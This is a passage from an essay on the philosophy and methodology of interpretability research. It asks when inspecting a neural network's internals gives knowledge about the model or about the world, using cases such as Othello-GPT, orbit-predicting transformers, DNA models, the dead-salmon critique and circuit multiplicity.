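The counting network counts the switches that are up and cancels the result if there are two. The comparing network has one unit for "only a" and another for "only b". In a real hallway, two wires usually run between the switches, one carrying the current when only a is up and the other when only b is up. The comparing network therefore has much the same structure as the wiring, unlike the counting network. But both networks are perfectly reliable, and someone could describe either with perfect accuracy.

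To tell which network resembles the wiring, someone has to alter the wiring. If an electrician cuts one of the two wires, the light might come on only when b alone is up. Disabling one unit of the comparing network has the same effect, but disabling either unit of the counting network does not. Without its second unit, for example, the counting network predicts that the light is on when both switches are up.

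Oh and Jin's conclusion about knowledge recalls Gettier. Suppose a scientist happens to have the comparing network and concludes from it that the hallway has two wires. She is right, but with the counting network she would have had equally good evidence for a false conclusion. Her belief is true by luck, so it isn't knowledge.

Their argument does not depend on perfect models. They suggest that an X-ray classifier might respond to how patients lie on the table. If ill patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can test, no amount of testing will reveal that the classifier relies on position. To detect this, researchers would need an image of an ill patient who lies the way healthy patients do. They would have to alter an image or find a ward that puts all its patients in the same position, and either way they would need to know something about patients as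 well as the model.

Reliability can still be some evidence of shared structure, however. Suppose researchers train 100 networks, of which 10 share the structure of the phenomenon. All 10 predict it well, and so do 30 of the other 90. A network chosen at random has a 10 per cent chance of sharing the structure, but one chosen from those that predict well has a 25 per cent chance. Oh and Jin could reply that nobody can supply such numbers without outside knowledge of how often networks find the right structure, and this seems correct. They list evidence from systems whose structure is already known as one thing that could fill the gap.

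### Possible and actual explanations

Oh and Jin distinguish two ways of using an explained model in science. On the strong reading, the model shows how a phenomenon actually works. On the weak reading, it shows a way the phenomenon might work, which gives scientists a hypothesis to test. They reject the strong reading unless there is further evidence. They accept the weak one, but even this needs some outside support. For example, a description of the counting network tells us only about that network until someone has a reason to think that a real light might work by counting.

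The philosopher Emily Sullivan applies this distinction between possible and actual explanations to machine learning. As Oh (2024) summarises her account in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, rather than the model's opacity. A scientist moves from a possible explanation to an actual one by reducing link uncertainty, which she can do without understanding everything inside the model. The hallway example illustrates her point, because both networks are completely transparent, yet only cutting a wire shows which one resembles the hallway.

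In later work, Sullivan argues that a model can be useful without resembling its target at all, if scientists have a sound way of translating facts about the model into claims about the world. Oh and Jin take this as support for their own view, because the translation has to come from somewhere other than the model.

Oh's 2024 paper is compatible with this, despite its title. Oh defends post-hoc explanations, which people produce for a model after training it, against critics such as Cynthia Rudin, who objects that they only approximate what the model does. Oh replies that science has always used simplifications. An explanation can contribute to knowledge without being entirely true if scientists know roughly where it fails and test the hypotheses they get from it. This is a good defence of using such explanations to find hypotheses, but the tests still have to supply most of the warrant.

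Scientists can use the model to choose which of thousands of possible hypotheses to test first. How much work this saves depends on how often models find real structure. Researchers can look for evidence on this in games and in physics, where they already know the structure.

### Networks that play board games

One test case is Othello-GPT, which learned Othello from lists of moves alone. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes a version with 25.3 million weights trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), more than 99 per cent of the moves it predicts are legal. It updates an internal representation of the board, then uses that representation to compute which moves are legal.

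The first evidence for an internal board came from probes that were themselves small networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that such a probe might be computing the board instead of reading it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), editing single squares of the internal board changed the network's predicted moves to suit the altered board, which addresses this worry. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a linear probe, which can compute much less by itself, could also read the board. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports similar results for chess.

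Othello-GPT therefore shares some of the game's structure, but researchers could recognise this structure because they already knew the game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls the necessary links "bridge principles". They include the convention that each move in the list stands for a square, and the rule for getting a position from a series of moves.

A researcher who had the network and the lists of moves but had never heard of Othello might discover that the network tracks 64 things, each in one of three states. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, so its representation of every disc changes when the turn passes, except for the discs that the move has flipped. If she assumed that the world had the same structure, she would conclude that nearly all the discs change at every turn. Most discs on a real board stay as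 they are, so her conclusion would be false even though the network was reliable and she had described it faithfully.

Networks can also represent a game in ways that people don't expect. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), a network trained on Sudoku represented the puzzle by the larger groups of cells that the rules constrain, rather than cell by cell.

A network that has the right structure for one task may not use it for another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Othello and then gave them small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for any two games that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 means it always does, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one not trained on Othello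 scored 0.71.

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the whole board. Some of the boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. They suggest that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. This doesn't contradict the interventions on Othello-GPT, because further training can change what a network relies on. Still, an internal board is a good reason to trust the network's predictions of legal moves, but a weaker reason to trust a version retrained to report which player has more discs.

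### Networks that predict orbits

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also finds the force. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with a score above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its outputs. The correct formula is

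F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them correct. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't depend on the distance at all. The program was not to blame, because it found Newton's law when the team gave it the outputs of a model trained on the true masses, positions and velocities.

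*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how the network received its data. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added some noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

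They also varied how many past positions the network could see. In Newton's theory, two positions in quick succession are enough to predict the next one, at least approximately:

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous − (GM r_now / |r_now|³) Δt²

Here each r is a position relative to the sun, Δt is the time between positions, and GM measures the strength of the sun's pull. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun.

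The researchers then used linear probes to look for the force and the dimensions of the ellipse. A probe that reads a quantity perfectly scores 1.

| Past positions the network can see | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given two past positions seems to use a method somewhat like Newton's, and the one given a hundred seems to use one somewhat like Kepler's. They are real counterparts of the two hallway networks, although their predictions don't agree perfectly. The network given a hundred positions predicted more accurately because it was less sensitive to noise. A scientist hoping to discover the force would therefore have been wrong to choose the more reliable network.

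The evidence is incomplete because Liu and colleagues used probes to show that the networks encode these quantities, but did not use interventions to show that the networks use them. The Keplerian network did find some structure, since orbits are ellipses to a good approximation. But it lacks the cause of the orbits, which a scientist would need to predict, say, the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

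Posner and colleagues conclude from results like these that interpretability is about "the *model*, not the *world*". They propose building networks out of reusable mechanisms from the start, so that training favours explanations. Limiting the network to two positions was a simple step in this direction, but it worked because the researchers knew that Newton's law needs only two. Oh and Jin point out that structure found this way comes partly from the designer's assumptions. It still has value, because an assumption such as "the future depends only on the recent past" is much weaker than Newton's law, and the network still had to find the force. A scientist studying an unknown phenomenon would have to try several such assumptions and test the results.

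### Features that biologists can test

In biology, researchers can sometimes check a feature that others found inside a model against independent evidence. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, reported a feature that responds to prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Nobody had trained the model to label prophages. *LAMBDA*, a separate test of methods for finding prophages, applied the feature to its own set of genomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the feature scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier that used the same model. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to something else.

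This is good evidence that Evo 2 represents something real, if imperfectly. But biologists already knew about prophages, so the feature matched existing knowledge and did not add to it.

Prima Mente used Pleiades, its 7-billion-weight model of human DNA, to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company looked for the basis of these predictions in an attempt to make a new discovery. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all were strongly correlated with fragment length. Goodfire had expected the main signal to be methylation, a chemical modification of DNA that earlier research had linked to the disease.

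The team then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone and tested it on 25 people from a different study. They measured how often it ranked a random patient above a random healthy person, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

| Information used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
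| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The new participants differed from the original 81 in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, and their samples may have gone through different laboratory procedures. A classifier that relied on a clue found only in the original data, like the markers on the Covid-19 X-rays, would probably have failed here. The combined classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it does not simply detect any brain disease.

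But 25 people is a very small sample. The interval for fragment length reaches almost down to chance and overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so the test doesn't establish that fragment length is the better signal. Even a much larger test of this kind would show only that fragment length predicts the disease. Goodfire grants that the lengths might reflect the disease itself or something else that accompanies it, and that only laboratory experiments could establish a biological mechanism. Inspection gave the researchers a hypothesis they had not expected, and the results from the new participants gave it modest support.

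## Whether findings from inspection can themselves be trusted

Goodfire could check its idea about fragment lengths on new participants because laboratories can measure DNA without using the model. Claims about what happens inside a model are harder to check. When a researcher reports that a classifier relies on a marker, the evidence comes from probes, dictionaries and interventions, and any of these can mislead. A sceptic could turn this into a general argument:

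1. An inspection finding gives a person warrant for relying on a model only if she has warrant for the finding.
2. She has warrant for the finding only if someone has checked the tool that produced it.
3. Every such check uses another tool, which needs a check of its own.
4. So the checks never end, and no finding gives her warrant.

Reliabilists reject the second premise, because they think a tool has to be reliable but nobody has to have shown that it is. Internalists can reject the third. A thermometer's maker can calibrate it without another thermometer by putting it in melting ice and then in boiling water. She can see the ice melting and the water boiling, and she knows what the reading should be in each case. The regress argument would wrongly imply that nobody can trust a thermometer.

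Researchers can calibrate inspection tools in the same way, on cases where they already know the answer. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a tool that measures how much of one direction in activation space lies within the space spanned by three others. Reblitz-Richardson used it to test whether the direction for refusing a request, in the open model OLMo 3 7B, belongs to the model's representation of morality. Moral directions left out of the three should have scored high. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while 5 per cent of random directions scored above 0.557. A low score for refusal would therefore not have shown that refusal is separate from morality, because the tool didn't distinguish even known moral directions from random ones at that token.

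This happened because activations at that token vary in only about 15 independent ways. When a random direction in n dimensions is projected onto any three of them, the projection typically keeps about √(3/n) of the original length. That fraction is 0.05 for 1,000 dimensions, but 0.45 for 14.7, the figure for this token.

Some findings can be checked with arithmetic alone, without a further tool. For example, the contributions of each part of a model to the refusal direction should add up to the true value. When Reblitz-Richardson added them up, the total was 3.05 times that value. The error passed the original check, which required only that the total be at least 0.90 times the true value. The calculation had left out a rescaling step, and including it brought the ratio to 0.9999.

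These cases come from one research programme and four models. Calibration also may not carry over to new conditions. A thermometer that is accurate in ice and boiling water may be wrong in a furnace, and a tool that works on a small network with a known mechanism may fail on a large one. Calibration therefore ends the regress only for uses that resemble the calibration cases.

### The dead salmon and other faults

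In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after this study, uses "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers analyze a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

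The salmon is an example of estimation error, the first of four faults that the paper distinguishes. Estimation error includes variation between samples and failure to correct for the number of tests. Suppose a researcher tests whether each of 1,000 units in a network responds to sarcasm, and counts a unit as a hit if chance alone would produce so strong a result only 5 per cent of the time. If no unit responds to sarcasm, she should still expect

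1,000 × 0.05 = 50

hits. If 20 units do respond to it and the test detects 80 per cent of them, she will get 16 real hits and about 49 false ones, so only a quarter of her hits will be real. A common correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.005 per cent, the expected number of false hits falls to 0.05, though she will also miss some of the weaker real ones.

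*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an example of a false finding. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT, an early language model, whose weights were still random. Without a correction, their analysis found patterns of activity that seemed to track whether a review was positive.

Collecting more data reduces estimation error but not misspecification, where even the best explanation of the kind being considered fits poorly. Linear probes on Othello-GPT did poorly when researchers labelled the discs black or white instead of "mine" or "theirs", and more games would not have helped.

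The third fault is non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could test every explanation of certain kinds. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed the rule for the hallway light, which is on when exactly one of two switches is up. The team found 85 circuits within it that each reproduced its output perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit could be interpreted in 535.8 ways as a series of logical steps such as "and" and "or", for a total of 45,543 explanations.

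They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for the rule and looking for each in the network. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, even when the researchers altered the intermediate steps, and between them they had 159 possible locations in it. Unlike the earlier example, where two hallway networks computed the same rule in different ways, this single network seems to compute the rule in thousands of ways.

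As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn up to four rules at once. Two switches give only four cases to explain, so it isn't surprising that many explanations fit. A language model has far more cases to get right, which might leave fewer explanations, but it also has far more parts, and nobody can count the explanations for a network of that size.

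The last fault is a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* re-examined an experiment in which probes read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a probe scored about 0.45 on the vectors that enter the first layer, and about 0.38 after those vectors had passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers eventually did clearly better than the random ones, so they did add something. But citing the probe's whole score as evidence that the layers build a map would credit them with information that was already in their input.

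### One behaviour and thousands of analyses

If many explanations fit a behaviour, two competent analysts could study the same model and report different ones, which would make an audit of little use. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often this would happen with circuits. Mahale wanted to know whether circuits could serve as evidence when companies document how high-risk systems work, as the European Union's AI Act requires.

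The study, published in August 2026, used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and a standard task. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst makes when looking for the circuit, including how to disable a component, how to score a circuit and how large to let it grow. Each option came from a published implementation. One option crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the rule for choosing a size. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned it into a statement of its size and which layers matter most.

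Mahale then calculated the probability that two analyses lead to different statements, which is approximately

F = 1 − Σ p_c²

where p_c is the share of analyses that lead to statement c. If half led to one statement and half to another, F would be 50 per cent.

| Analyses compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Those with the same scoring method | 59.4% |
| Those with circuits of the same size, comparing layers only | 27.1% |
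| Random circuits of the same size, comparing layers only | 38.2% |

In 41.1 per cent of the analyses, the conclusion was that a large circuit lies mainly in the early layers. In 28.5 per cent, the next largest share, it was that a small circuit lies mainly in the late layers. Mahale says that these conclusions contradict each other, but they may both be true, because the few strongest connections could be in the late layers even if most of the connections that contribute something are in the early ones. The 27.1 per cent figure is therefore a better measure of real disagreement. It is lower than for random circuits, so the analyses do find something, but more than a quarter of pairs still point to different parts of the model.

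To test whether the circuits were different descriptions of one mechanism, Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60 per cent of examples, but circuits with the same accuracy would have agreed almost as often by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.015, so they are not interchangeable.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes getting the same numbers again from reaching the same conclusion with a different set-up. Mahale's circuits did well by the first standard, since changing the random sample of prompts made almost no difference, but badly by the second. Mahale's study covers one old model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a test on a second model. But *Certified Circuits* (2026) also describes earlier work in which circuits changed substantially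 when researchers paraphrased the prompts or swapped in equivalent examples.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Sparse dictionaries have a similar problem. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) describe experiments in which Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger dictionary were absent from a smaller one, and features from the larger dictionary could be broken down into combinations of others.

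A larger dictionary has room for features that a smaller one lacks, and both can be accurate, just as a large atlas shows villages that a small one leaves out. The missing features are a problem mainly for negative findings. If a researcher finds no feature for a marker on a scan, the dictionary may have been too small.

The second result is more damaging, because people often treat features as a model's basic units. If a feature labelled "Texas" breaks down into one for "US state" and another for "southern", then whether the model has a single representation of Texas may depend on the size of the dictionary. If intervening on the "Texas" feature changed the answer, that would still be good evidence that the feature's direction affects the output, but it wouldn't show that the feature is one of the model's basic units.

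### Interventions that mislead

Interventions meant to reveal what a model uses can appear to reveal a mechanism that its behaviour doesn't depend on. Suppose a model computes z + 2y and outputs "Austin" if the result is positive and "Sacramento" if it is negative. On ordinary prompts, z is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, and y is always 0. Another number, x, equals z on these prompts, but no later layer uses it.

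A researcher who has not found z looks at x and y. She suspects the direction (1, 1) represents the state, so she replaces the component along that direction in a prompt about Texas with the one from a prompt about California. This moves (x, y) from (1, 0) to (0, −1).

| What she copies from the California prompt | x | y | z | z + 2y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Austin |
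| x | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Austin |
| y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Austin |
| The component along (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Sacramento |
| z | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Sacramento |

The edit along (1, 1) has the effect she expected, but on ordinary prompts the answer depends only on z. Her direction combines a number that differs between the states but doesn't affect the answer with one that would affect the answer but never varies. Copying x and y separately reveals the mistake, because neither copy changes the answer.

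Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit to a language model's internal representations can activate a "dormant" pathway that plays no part in the normal computation. Lin and Liu recount a case in which patching the seemingly correct direction changed the behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction perpendicular to it.

The edits that made Gemma answer "Sacramento" seem less exposed to this illusion because the researchers took their directions from the words "Texas" and "California" instead of searching for the direction with the largest effect. Their control with random directions doesn't rule out the illusion, however, since a random direction would also have failed in the example above.

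An intervention can also mislead if it is made after the model's decision is fixed. Reblitz-Richardson compared how strongly two models reacted when edits added harmful content to their activations and when edits removed it. In layer 16, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.82, which suggested that it moved easily towards refusing and hardly at all in the other direction, while OLMo scored −0.20. But Llama's decision whether to refuse was already fixed by layer 16, so removing the harmful content there had little effect. In layer 12, before the decision was fixed in either model, Llama scored −0.28 and OLMo −0.54, and most of the difference between them was gone.

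### What the remedies can establish

Lin and Liu propose that anyone who makes a causal claim about a network should state the assumptions the claim depends on, as economists do when they estimate the effect of a policy. Someone who patches activations, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Five of the ten treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. In a larger audit, two people found no such section in 30 papers, but they worked from titles and abstracts, which wouldn't be expected to contain one.

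A stated assumption can still be false, but stating it shows readers what would undercut the finding, so they can look for it or ask whether anyone has.

Causal tests can do more, provided the claim matches the test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) holds that an intervention should be able, in principle, to disprove any claim about a model's internals. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of a model that refuses some requests to explain which claims different kinds of evidence support.

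| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded there | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on prompts like those tested | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
| On one particular prompt, a certain change would have led to refusal | The change makes the difference for that prompt | It makes the difference for others |

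More varied interventions can also reduce the number of explanations that fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, and the circuit containing only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves only the account that includes both units.

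In this example the researcher knew which interventions to try. In a large network, one pathway may take over only in certain contexts, and it is hard to know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

Controls on untrained networks address a different problem, which is that a method might find the same thing in a network that has learned nothing. The researcher gives B copies of the network random weights, applies the same method to each, and calculates

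p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat the random copies only in the middle layers.

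A finding that disappears when the network's weights are replaced with random ones depends on something the network learned, though this test doesn't establish what. A finding that remains doesn't mean the trained network lacks the information, since much of it may be in the words themselves and survive a pass through random layers. Sparse autoencoders also need this control, because researchers have used them to find apparently interpretable features in networks with random weights.

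Finally, researchers can check whether independent methods agree. Méloux and colleagues cite a framework by Vilas and colleagues in which an explanation becomes more trustworthy as it passes more kinds of test. In a small example from Reblitz-Richardson's work, a patch in Llama had erratic effects on refusal, which could have meant that the method had failed, but the same patch consistently affected the model's moral judgements. The method was therefore working, and the effects on refusal were erratic because the model already refused nearly all of the test requests.

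Agreement between methods makes it less likely that a finding is an artefact of one of them. As with the images of black holes, agreement adds little if the methods share an assumption. Probes and sparse autoencoders, for example, usually both rely on the assumption that a model represents things as directions. Agreement also cannot settle cases where several explanations would pass every test.

### Whether there is one correct explanation

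Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the view assumed so far, that a network has one true mechanism that researchers might find or miss. They hold that a network that succeeds on new cases already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which consists of the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call a researcher's account faithful only if its steps match the network's activations layer by layer, not just the network's outputs.

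They rely on the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend the view that successful scientific theories are approximately true, and they apply it twice:

1. Neural networks make accurate predictions about new cases.
2. This would be a miracle unless their internal structure roughly matched the structure of what they predict.
3. So there is a real explanation inside the network to be found.
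4. If a researcher's account predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions bear it out, this would be a miracle unless the account roughly matched that explanation.
5. So such an account is probably close to the truth about the network.

The second premise is doubtful, since the network that predicted orbits best did not contain the force that causes them. The later steps are more plausible, because a network might contain a real mechanism even if that mechanism is a poor guide to the world. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further conclusion, that the explanation is unique, doesn't follow. If an account succeeds because it is roughly right, another account that succeeds equally well has the same claim to be right.

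Méloux and colleagues' results seem to make this a practical problem. A realist could answer that many of their 45,543 explanations leave out parts of the network, so they don't match all of its activations. Requiring an explanation to cover the whole network would rule these out. The most complete explanation, a list of every multiplication and addition, is certainly correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this, but point out that such a list is not a good explanation because it is neither short nor illuminating. The dispute is about whether there is also a single correct explanation at a level people can understand.

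On the rival view, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends, an explanation is a simplified substitute for the network, and people judge it by the questions they want to answer. For an explanation e, the error is

L(e) = average over the chosen questions of the difference between the network's answer and the answer that e gives

Someone who wants to predict a model's outputs and someone who wants to alter its behaviour may need different explanations. But once people have fixed the questions, the kinds of explanation they will accept and the measure of error, it is a matter of fact which explanation has the lowest error, though several may tie. Researchers could choose questions that favour the explanation they like, so they should report their choice. Dropping difficult questions never makes a perfect explanation unique. For example, without the interventions on A and B, three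 accounts fit the network with two copying units equally well.

Méloux and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues objected to edits that misrepresent a model's mechanism by activating dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found through such edits can still be useful for predicting and controlling the model. That reply may be good enough if the aim is only to steer a model, but not if the aim is to find out why the model gave its ordinary answer.

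The two views are closer than they first appear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts its users already have and how much precision they need. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject realism outright, but argues that realists need evidence that singles out the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues say that evidence usually narrows the possibilities to a class of explanations, which depends on how researchers can interact with the model. For example, if only one of two iron filings is magnetised, a magnet can tell them apart even though they look and weigh the same.

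When several explanations fit the evidence, someone citing an inspection finding often only needs them to agree on the point she is relying on. Suppose two circuits for the scan classifier fit the evidence equally well, one in the early layers and one in the late layers, and both imply that the label depends on the marker. A doctor can cite this dependence as a reason to distrust the label on an unmarked scan, whichever circuit is right and even if there is no fact about which one is.

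She is in a weaker position if she cites a circuit as a reason to trust the classifier. Suppose that on one account the classifier responds to shadows in the lung, and on another, which fits every test so far, it responds to how the patient is lying. A realist would say that one account may be true, but that if she picked it without evidence against the other, her belief is true by luck, like Smith's, and is not knowledge. On the purpose-relative view, she has to ask whether the first account would predict the classifier's labels for patients like hers. If her patient is lying in an unusual position, the two accounts give different predictions. The tests so far don't show which one to use, but a new scan of the same patient in the usual position might.
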